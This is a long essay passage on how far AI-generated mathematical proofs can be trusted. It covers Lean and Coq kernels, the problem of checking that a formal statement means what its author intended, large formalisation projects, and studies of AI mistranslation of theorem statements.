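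Other mathematicians had different objections to Jaffe and Quinn. Atiyah found their attitude "too authoritarian" and thought new fields need a period of risky, loosely argued work. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how researchers use Thurston's essay, warns against generalizing from famous mathematicians' remarks, because mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are varied and unstable. Neither Thurston nor Jaffe and Quinn measured how many errors each kind of checking catches.

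### Three objections to mass-produced proofs

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three original authors, returned to the subject after OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that a proof no person can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They object to producing proofs this way on three grounds, which they call specification, regress and utility.

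The specification objection is that a machine can prove the wrong statement. Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another hundred years to work out which solids the theorem applies to. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes when they write formal definitions, and so to prove trivial or irrelevant versions of a problem.

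Fukui agrees that trust now has to rest here, but sees this as an improvement. For a famous problem, experts can agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof to defend, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui accepts that most mathematics isn't like this, and that a statement needs more scrutiny when the person proving it also chose it. The objection is therefore much stronger against an ordinary AI-written paper, whose author usually supplies both the definitions and the proof.

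The regress objection is that somebody must check the checker. According to DeMillo and Lipton, a mathematician who trusts a proof in Lean must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system underneath and the language model that produced the argument. The language model doesn't belong on that list, at least while the checker is sound, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how somebody found it. To the rest of the objection, Fukui replies that the kernel is small and public, and that anyone can rerun the check, which they can't do with a referee's review.

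In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, the Montréal mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knew a result until he had studied it and convinced himself. He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean takes over part of the sceptic's role. But Friedman's teachers also trained him by challenging claims they did not really doubt, which Lean's kernel does not do for anyone.

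By Friedman's standard, mathematicians know very few of the theorems they use. Thurston says openly that authors need not read everything they cite. If everybody relies on authority for most things, the useful questions for an editor are how often a particular authority is wrong and whether anyone would find out. Formal checking may do better than a busy referee on both counts, provided the statement is right. But Friedman is right that a reader who accepts the check has no understanding of their own to fall back on if the check is wrong.

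The utility objection is that a proof may be of little use even when nothing is wrong with the statement or the software. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit, verified or not verified. They put its usefulness at "effectively zero" if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) make the more careful claim that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its various purposes in mathematics.

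"Zero" is too strong, because a mathematician who needs a theorem as one step in a larger argument can use it without understanding its proof. De Millo and colleagues counted such use as a source of confidence in 1979. Fukui adds that a checked theorem gives people who want to understand it a secure place to start. But the utility objection does affect trust. If nobody can generalise a proof or find a second route to its conclusion, the theorem goes without the most effective tests in step 2.

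### Perelman and Mochizuki

Two famous proofs show how little mathematicians' acceptance of a proof can depend on its publication in a journal. Grigori Perelman posted three papers on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 that proved the Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any finite three-dimensional space without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is topologically a sphere. He never submitted the papers to a journal. Several teams wrote long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in missing details, and mathematicians accepted the proof on that basis. Perelman turned down a Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010, as *Rereading Thurston* (2017) recounts.

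In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers where a + b = c. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at one step, Corollary 3.12, and said that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading. In 2021 a journal belonging to his own institute published the papers. He is its chief editor, though a special committee that excluded him made the decision. The papers have passed refereeing, but mathematicians have not generally accepted the proof.

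De Millo and colleagues' account fits both histories. The important factor was whether other experts could rebuild the argument in their own words, and they could rebuild Perelman's. The teams' write-ups were also much better evidence than a referee's approval, because anybody could read them and look for mistakes.

Mochizuki's papers show how slow and inconclusive the same process can be. Six years passed before Scholze and Stix reported the gap, and three years later a journal and much of the field still disagreed. A proof that mathematicians have not accepted may still be correct. Fukui notes that nobody has formalised Mochizuki's argument, so no proof assistant has checked it. Formalising it would at least require someone to write out what Corollary 3.12 needs, as it required Fukui to write out the missing claim about magic squares.

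### Attention as the limit

Uptake by a community is one way of checking proofs and, like any other, it can handle only a limited number. It requires a readable argument, experts with time to read it and, preferably, an author who answers questions. Agreement forms gradually, with no certificate and often no clear date.

Kallel and El Louadi put the maximum number of results a field can check each year at H/a, where H is the hours of expert reading time available that year and a is the hours a competent check of one result takes. For example, 20 experts who can each spare 50 hours a year can check at most 25 results if each check takes 40 hours. OpenAI reported a computing cost of under $2,000 per problem for ten results it published in August 2026. At that price, $100,000 pays for at least 50 results, leaving aside failed attempts. When people wrote all the proofs, the writers were also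 the readers, so the number of proofs and the time available to check them tended to grow together, but AI systems produce more proofs without increasing H.

Kallel and El Louadi compare two results from OpenAI. In May 2026 a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and other researchers absorbed the result within weeks.

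One of the August results was a counterexample, with a complete Lean proof, to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about certain infinite groups. Within a day somebody published a critique claiming that the groups in the counterexample did not satisfy a condition in the conjecture. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it and suspected that a machine had written it. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later the dispute was still open. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell from the public record, no specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and reported what it meant.

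The five mathematicians published on the day the May result was announced, so they must have seen the argument earlier. The August result apparently didn't have expert readers from the start, though a company can arrange for them. Two results from one company cannot prove a general rule, and the Connes problem may simply be harder to explain.

Formal checking may even reduce the attention a statement gets. A person who follows a proof line by line has to understand the definitions and is likely to notice an odd one. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this check happened as part of reading. Once a kernel has verified the proof, fewer people have a reason to read it, so an error in the definitions is more likely to go unnoticed.

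De Millo and colleagues quote an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year in the 1970s, most of them ignored. An ignored theorem does little harm while nobody relies on it. That changes if AI systems build many new proofs on formal results that no person has examined.

### Rules that protect attention

As a test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that anyone who claims an AI system has solved an important problem present the result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so nobody can complain of being excluded. The speaker has to explain the proof, defend its definitions and answer questions, and loses some reputation if it turns out to be nonsense. This makes the author do some work before asking for other people's time, but a good talk does not make a proof correct, just as Kempe's clear prose did not make his correct.

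STOC's rules for 2027 have a similar effect. The programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions still roughly doubled, though they might have risen more without the rules.

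Mathematicians have also responded collectively, with the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Jim Portegies presented it at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, according to *mathematics is not rational really*, a post by a member of the panel that discussed it there. The blogger Simanaitis (2026) calls the declaration a much-needed guardrail and quotes a fear that a few wealthy corporations could destroy the social institutions that let mathematics flourish.

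The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered Perelman the million dollars, has the most explicit rule about acceptance by other mathematicians. A solution to one of its prize problems must appear in a qualifying publication, go through a two-year waiting period and gain "general acceptance". If the abc conjecture had been on the institute's list, Mochizuki's papers would have met the publication requirement more easily than the acceptance one. Fukui thinks the waiting period belongs to a time when nobody could check correctness directly and is obsolete for problems with an agreed formal statement.

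Eight of the nine past errors in the earlier table lasted longer than the two-year wait, although the table over-represents long-lived errors. Prize problems attract far more readers than most papers, so their errors should surface sooner, as Wiles's did. When a kernel has already checked the proof, the wait is useful mainly because it gives people time to examine the formal statement, and it helps only if somebody qualified does so.

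## How Lean and Coq check a proof

In both Lean and Coq, a large program helps people or AI systems build a formal proof, and a small one, the kernel, checks it. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and it is now the more widely used of the two. Coq is older and comes from Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

### A small theorem, step by step

If two statements A and B are both true, then "A and B and A" is true as well. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the system's tutorial, uses this fact as its first example. With the letters changed, it looks like this:

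```
theorem tiny (A B : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact a
  · apply And.intro
    · exact b
    · exact a
```

The first line is the formal statement. Programming languages sort values into types, so that 7 is a whole number and "seven" is a piece of text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its values are its proofs, so `a : A` means that a is a proof of A. The brackets list the theorem's assumptions: two statements, A and B (`Prop` is short for proposition), and a proof of each. The conclusion follows the brackets. The symbol ∧ means "and", and Lean groups the conclusion as A ∧ (B ∧ A). To prove the theorem, an author has to build a value of that type.

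Lean and Coq can check proofs by checking types because the rules for types match the rules of logic, as Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* (2008). A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B is a proof that A implies B. Applying the function to a proof of A gives a proof of B, which is an ordinary logical inference. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A followed by a proof of B.

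Everything after `by` is the proof script, a list of instructions that Lean users call tactics. `And.intro` is the rule that makes a proof of "X and Y" out of a proof of X and a proof of Y. After each instruction, Lean shows the author what is left to prove:

| Instruction | Still to prove |
|---|---|
| (start) | A ∧ (B ∧ A) |
| `apply And.intro` | A, and B ∧ A |
| `exact a` | B ∧ A |
| `apply And.intro` | B, and A |
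| `exact b` | A |
| `exact a` | nothing |

The kernel never sees this script. A program called the elaborator carries out the instructions, fills in details the author left out, and produces a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument:

```
fun A B a b => And.intro a (And.intro b a)
```

Given proofs a and b, the term pairs b with a, then pairs a with the result. The tutorial also proves the same theorem with a two-line script, which produces exactly the same term.

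The kernel works out the term's type from the inside out. Since b proves B and a proves A, the inner pair proves B ∧ A. Since a proves A, the whole expression proves A ∧ (B ∧ A). The kernel compares this with the statement the author declared and accepts the theorem because the two match. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, this comparison decides whether a proof is valid. If the author had swapped a and b in the inner pair, the term would prove A ∧ (A ∧ B). That statement is also true, but the kernel would reject the term because the author declared a different one.

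Coq works in much the same way, and can display the term while it is still incomplete. The forum thread *Leans version of "Show Proof"?* (Bies, 2022) gives a three-instruction example. After the first instruction, the term is a function with a hole in place of its result, and the later instructions fill the hole.

### Placeholders and axioms

An author who cannot yet prove a step can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean gives a warning but lets the author continue as if the step were proved. This is useful in large projects, where people can state the main theorem and its lemmas first and then divide the missing proofs among themselves.

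A Lean theorem can look fully proved even when it depends on an unproved lemma. If the lemma's proof is just `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, the editor still shows the usual pair of blue ticks beside a theorem that uses the lemma, because the theorem's own proof is complete. Lean's reference manual therefore describes a second check, the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other results. An unproved step appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

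For the small theorem above the list is empty. Most serious mathematics in Lean uses some of three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a definition groups objects into classes, related objects give the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty.

Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Authors can declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it.

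### Why the checker can be simple

A proof can be easier to check than to find, just as it is easier to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to factor 8,051. An author may need months of searching, a clever tactic or a language model to find a proof term, but checking the term only requires applying fixed rules to an expression that spells everything out. As Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains, the elaborator settles ambiguous notation, works out missing details and translates complicated definitions into simpler ones, so the kernel doesn't have to.

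A buggy tactic or a language model that makes things up may produce a faulty term, but the kernel will then reject the term.

Small kernels are also easier to inspect. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code, few enough for a person to check by hand, according to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*. Lean's kernel is more complicated, but programmers have written independent versions of it in other languages, and users can export a proof and check it with several of them.

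Lean's reference manual describes an exception to the rule that nobody has to trust the large program. Lean code can perform arbitrary actions on a computer while Lean is building a proof, so a hostile author could tamper with the check or change what a statement appears to mean. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and for both it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and can run it through several kernels.

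### What acceptance guarantees

If the kernel is sound and accepts a theorem, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. This is a much stronger assurance than a referee can give, because it covers every step, including the tedious ones, and does not depend on the author's reputation or on how tired the reader was.

Checking a proof in Lean or Coq does not establish that the statement means what its author intended, or that it is important. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

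Acceptance also does not show that the proof in the original paper is correct. A formal proof can take a different route from the written one or repair a mistake in it, and the kernel does not compare the two. The theorem is then true, but a reader who uses a method from the paper could still repeat the mistake, as happened with the faulty lemma about gaps between primes.

A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because it shows only that this particular term does not prove this particular statement. The author may have made a mathematical error, or may not have finished translating a correct argument. A kernel has no useful false alarm rate because it cannot check a correct written proof until someone formalises it. For most of the history of proof assistants, nearly all proofs went unformalised because formalising took so long.

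### Four large projects

People have usually taken on that work for a specific reason.

| Result | System | Years | Reason for formalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Coq | 2000–2005 | Readers could not check the computer code |
| Odd order theorem | Coq | 2006–2012 | To learn how to build large formal theories |
| Kepler conjecture | HOL Light, Isabelle | 2003–2014 | Referees could not certify the proof |
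| Scholze's theorem in condensed mathematics | Lean | 2020–2022 | The author was unsure of it |

The four-colour theorem had a correct proof by 1976, but part of that proof was a computer program. In 1995 other mathematicians produced a simpler version that also relied on code. Kempe's argument had failed for a country with five neighbours, and the new version replaced that case with 633 larger map fragments for which his kind of argument works. Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, observed that running a program many times on the same input is poor evidence that it is right, because the most common cause of error is a programmer's mistake, which recurs on every run.

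In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove in Coq that part of the code used to prove the four-colour theorem was correct, and succeeded. But his proof showed only that the code met its specification, and he had no proof that the specification was right. He solved this by formalising the whole theorem. Once the final statement is the four-colour theorem itself, nobody has to inspect the intermediate specifications, because the proof could not be completed if one of them were wrong.

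Gonthier could not have written out a separate proof for every case, because the largest fragments, 137 of the 633, have about 20 million cases each. Instead he wrote a procedure for testing a fragment and proved once, in Coq, that whenever the procedure returns "true", the fragment has the required property. Coq's kernel can calculate while it compares types, so it can run the procedure itself, and the proof for each fragment is only a couple of lines long. A computer still checks a great many cases, as in 1976, but now a proof covers the program that checks them.

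He then led a larger team in formalising the odd order theorem, which states that any finite group (a mathematical description of symmetry) with an odd number of elements can be broken down into the simplest possible pieces. Walter Feit and John Thompson had published a 255-page proof in 1963, the first major step in classifying the finite simple groups. Gonthier told Knies, in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, that his colleagues thought he had delusions of grandeur when he first suggested formalising it. The work took over six years and 170,000 lines. Much of it went into formalising textbook algebra that the 1963 proof assumes, and *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* describes the resulting libraries as reusable.

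Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture is the clearest example of a proof that human referees could not fully check. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998, and it combined about 250 pages of argument with 3 gigabytes of computer calculations. A panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and reportedly ended up "99% certain", because they could not check every calculation. As Fukui recounts, Hales launched a project called Flyspeck in 2003, while the review was stalled, to formalise the whole proof. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with the referees' caveat, and Flyspeck finished in August 2014.

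Peter Scholze, one of the two mathematicians who reported the gap in Mochizuki's papers, had doubts about one of his own proofs. In December 2020 he asked the Lean community to check a central theorem of condensed mathematics, a new framework for combining algebra with ideas about continuity. Volunteers completed the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022. Scholze requested this check while his theory was still new, whereas Voevodsky's false lemma had been in use for six or seven years before anyone examined every step.

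By then formalising was becoming quicker, partly because authors could reuse what others had added to Mathlib. Organisers also began writing blueprints, which list every statement a proof needs and the earlier statements each one depends on, so that many people can work at once. In November 2023 Terence Tao and collaborators started formalising a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture within days of its release. They finished on 5 December, though few new papers could attract a team like that.

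### Errors that formalising has exposed

These projects confirmed the theorems they set out to check, but people still found mistakes in the written proofs. During Flyspeck, Hales and his colleagues corrected errors in the original Kepler proof, and they published a list of them in 2010. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that a widely cited result in physics was itself wrong.

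The standard theory of particle physics has one set of Higgs fields, and a popular extension adds another. Such a theory needs a stable potential, meaning that the fields' energy cannot fall below some limit. A 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a test for stability that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith chose it for a physics library in Lean because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalise.

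The error is easy to follow with a little algebra. Ignoring details that don't affect the energy, any non-zero configuration of the fields has an overall size K and a direction k, which is a point in a ball of radius 1. The potential is

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. According to the 2006 paper, the potential is stable exactly when every direction has either J₄ > 0, or J₄ = 0 and J₂ ≥ 0. This sounds right. If J₄ is positive, the K² term wins when K is large, so V cannot fall for ever in that direction. Where J₂ is negative, the lowest value it reaches is −J₂²/(4J₄).

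But a potential with a lowest value in each direction may have no lowest value overall. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are two of the direction's coordinates. It passes the test because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and at that point of the ball k₂ is 0. Along the edge of the ball, where k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ, the lowest value of V is −0.25 at θ = 90°, about −33 at 10° and about −3,283 at 1°. This lowest value falls without limit as θ approaches zero, so the potential is unstable.

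A proof assistant would be good at exposing this sort of slip because the formal definition of stability requires one number c such that V ≥ c for all fields. An author has to supply c first and cannot choose a new one for each direction. In prose, a single bound for all fields can look almost the same as a separate bound for each direction.

Tooby-Smith does not expect the error to affect later work much. It concerns potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many authors use only the quartic part of the potential, for which the paper's conclusions still hold. But he finds it worrying that one of the first physics research papers anyone tried to formalise contained a false theorem. One paper is not enough to estimate an error rate, but he did not choose it because he suspected a mistake, and he had seen no sign in twenty years of literature that anyone else had found the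 error.

Fukui's work on magic squares, by contrast, ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample. He argued by induction on the number of different primes that divide the square's entries and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Induction proves the smallest cases first and then shows that each later case follows from earlier ones. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes. Only the general step needed the unproved claim that he had to add as a hypothesis.

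Fukui made the unproved claim a hypothesis, so the theorem states that if the claim holds, no such magic square exists. If he had declared it as an axiom, Lean would have accepted a theorem that appeared to settle the whole problem, and only the list of axioms would have shown that the claim was unproved. He had set himself a rule that only the three standard axioms counted. A mathematician who wants to complete the proof can now start with one precise claim, without reading the sixty pages to find out what is missing.

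Fukui had never written Lean before, and AI coding agents did most of the typing over several months. Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively. He regards this as an extra reason to trust that his formal statements mean what he intended, since people wrote and checked them all.

### How AI changed the cost

Two projects in 2026 showed how quickly AI could take over the translation. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work that included finding the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions. Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, began discussing a formal version with her in 2023, and volunteers joined them. Then the start-up Math, Inc. ran its AI system, Gauss, on the eight-dimensional proof and obtained a complete formalisation. For the related proof in 24 dimensions, Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean from the paper alone, according to Scientific American's *What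 happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. Hariharan's group had planned to use part of the project for an undergraduate thesis.

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was a far bigger job. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a five-year project to do it. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof, which dozens of copies of its model Claude had written between 7 and 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the output at 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib, and about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

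The odd order team averaged fewer than 80 lines a day, while the Claude agents averaged more than a million. Machine-written Lean is wordy, so this exaggerates the difference. But even if a careful human could have written the same proofs in a hundredth of the lines, the agents would have done the equivalent of most of the odd order project in eleven days.

Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used the Prove2Me platform, which keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, much like a blueprint, so that agents can see what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, although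 they sometimes told the agents what to prioritise. The agents also built on earlier human work, as 106 of the files are adapted from two previous projects, one of them Buzzard's.

Outsiders can check the theorem without relying on Anthropic, but they have to take its word for how little help the agents needed, and Anthropic is describing its own product. The proof is public and uses only the three standard axioms. Comparator matched its statement to the one already in Mathlib, and a separately written kernel accepted the proof. These checks don't confirm every page that Wiles published in 1995, because the agents followed a later, simplified account of his argument. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard as saying that the result tells us nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

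Smaller formalisations no longer need a company's computers. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. If costs like that become normal, a journal could reasonably ask for a formal proof with many submissions, and referees could spend their eight to ten hours on the statement and the ideas.

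Mathematicians who reuse theorems from the Fermat proof would need to be careful about which statements they rely on. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the statements. This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because even if an agent had defined some intermediate object wrongly, the proof would still have had to arrive at a statement about whole numbers that people wrote and can read. The intermediate theorems don't have this protection. For example, the archive proves results by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet only in the special cases that the argument needs. A mathematician who cites one of them has to read the formal statement, with all its definitions, to find out what the agents proved.

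## Does the formal statement say what the paper claims?

A kernel checks only the formal proof, so somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the paper's prose. An expert can do this in a minute if the statement is short and uses familiar terms. But some recent AI-written theorems depend on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody seems to have checked.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

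Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Apart from the choice of letters, Buzzard's Lean version is:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a false statement can be valid code. Requiring x, y and z to be greater than 0 would fix it.

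Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon find the mistake, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. Statements that are too easy to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function f on a compact set K (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) reaches a highest value.

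| Version | What the code says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is not empty, there is one x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True |
| Condition missing | The same, but K may be empty | False, because an empty set contains no x |
| Order swapped | For every y in K there is some x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, but trivial: take x = y |

The kernel would accept a one-line proof of the third version, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think Lean had checked a standard result in analysis. Tooby-Smith found the same kind of error in the Higgs paper, which used a separate bound for each direction instead of a single bound for all directions.

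A faulty formal statement can also make a true claim seem disproved. An AI system could refute the faulty Fermat statement in one line, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong. Disproofs are common enough for this to matter. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 problems answered by counterexample among the 372 in OpenAI's October release.

A formal statement can also have assumptions that cannot all be true, in which case any conclusion follows. It can state only a weaker corollary of the paper's claim, or use definitions that already contain the conclusion. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describes AI agents whose instructions list these faults as the most common way automatic formalisation fails. If an agent cannot prove the faithful statement, its instructions are to keep the statement and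 leave `sorry` in place of the proof.

### Definitions that run to thousands of lines

How much work it takes to check a statement depends on how much of the subject Mathlib already defines, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

The Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's prize problems, is much harder to state. By November 2026, a contributor had proposed a formal statement of it for *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems written in Lean. The statement relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet define some of the objects the conjecture mentions. A mistake in any of those added definitions could make the formal statement express a different conjecture.

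Buzzard's other example is a theorem with a finished proof. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had formally proved the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement is a few lines long, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines are definitions that determine what the theorem means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully.

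He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable.

This reasoning guards against errors that omit a group, but not against definitions that are too broad. In the extreme, a list ending with "any other finite simple group" would make the classification trivial. Nobody would miss that, but a slightly loose definition among 5,600 lines would be harder to spot. Checking those lines is a lot of work for a specialist, though far less than reading the hundreds of articles in the original proof.

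### What came with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of the problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study advised it on the release.

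Buzzard counted some Lean code with around 45 per cent of the papers. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42 per cent had a complete Lean certificate, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people had still not done the necessary tests for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

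Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not even include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete, so in these cases the code covers only intermediate results.

Paper 194, for example, claims a fully general proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that result impressive, but it is not the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper's Lean code compiled would believe that the kernel had checked far more than it had.

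The paper on the homotopy hypothesis, Grothendieck's idea about ∞-groupoids, may be another case. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the paper's code doesn't state the main theorem either. Kapranov and Voevodsky wrongly claimed to have proved the hypothesis in 1989, and the error lasted for decades. If the blogger is right, the subject's central claim still lacks a formal check.

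OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Papers with code may well be more reliable, but the withdrawals are poor evidence for that, because all three came from a single error and more than half of the papers had no code. Fourteen other papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

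### How often AI systems mistranslate

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems write a formal statement that compiles but means something else. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Each system had to translate the statements into Lean without proving them. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded every translation that compiled, and the researchers accepted a translation if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

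People checked these grades for one system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and send drafts to Lean. An expert read 70 of the translations that both models had accepted and agreed with the models on 67. Three reviewers read all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the grading, and the majority judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Rejections found to be real errors |
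|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 29 | 3 |

If the expert's sample is typical, about 6 of the agent's 131 accepted translations were also wrong. That would make roughly 60 wrong translations out of the 198 that compiled (30 per cent). The same three reviewers judged 59 translations by Harmonic's system Aristotle. Of these, 53 compiled, and a majority of the reviewers considered 6 of the 53 unfaithful (11 per cent).

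One of the agent's errors came from a convention in Mathlib. A textbook says that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The matrices are meant to be invertible, but the agent allowed any square matrix. Mathlib assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of a matrix that has none, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions but lacks the identity, and the formal statement is false. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

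In another error, the agent wrote a condition about loops in the plane that never referred to the loop it was meant to describe. The condition was therefore always true, and the formal statement lost half of the theorem's content.

Error messages from Lean led the agent to produce more correct translations, but also more wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this feedback and no other tool, the number of accepted translations rose from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but failed the grading rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until the errors stop can end up with valid code for a different theorem. Runs of one or two steps produced accepted translations 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent for runs of 19 to 24 steps, though harder statements probably also took more steps.

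The newer models did much better. AI models, rather than people, classified the 54 rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and found real errors in only 4. In one, Opus's translation was supposed to count the different groups with a given number of elements, but Lean filled in an unwanted default multiplication. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, which tended to mark down unusual but equivalent ways of writing a statement. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

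These results have several weaknesses. Nobody checked the newer models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so those models' true error rates are unknown. Opus 5.5 helped classify its own errors, and the classification method missed about one error in six when tested on translations that people had judged. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

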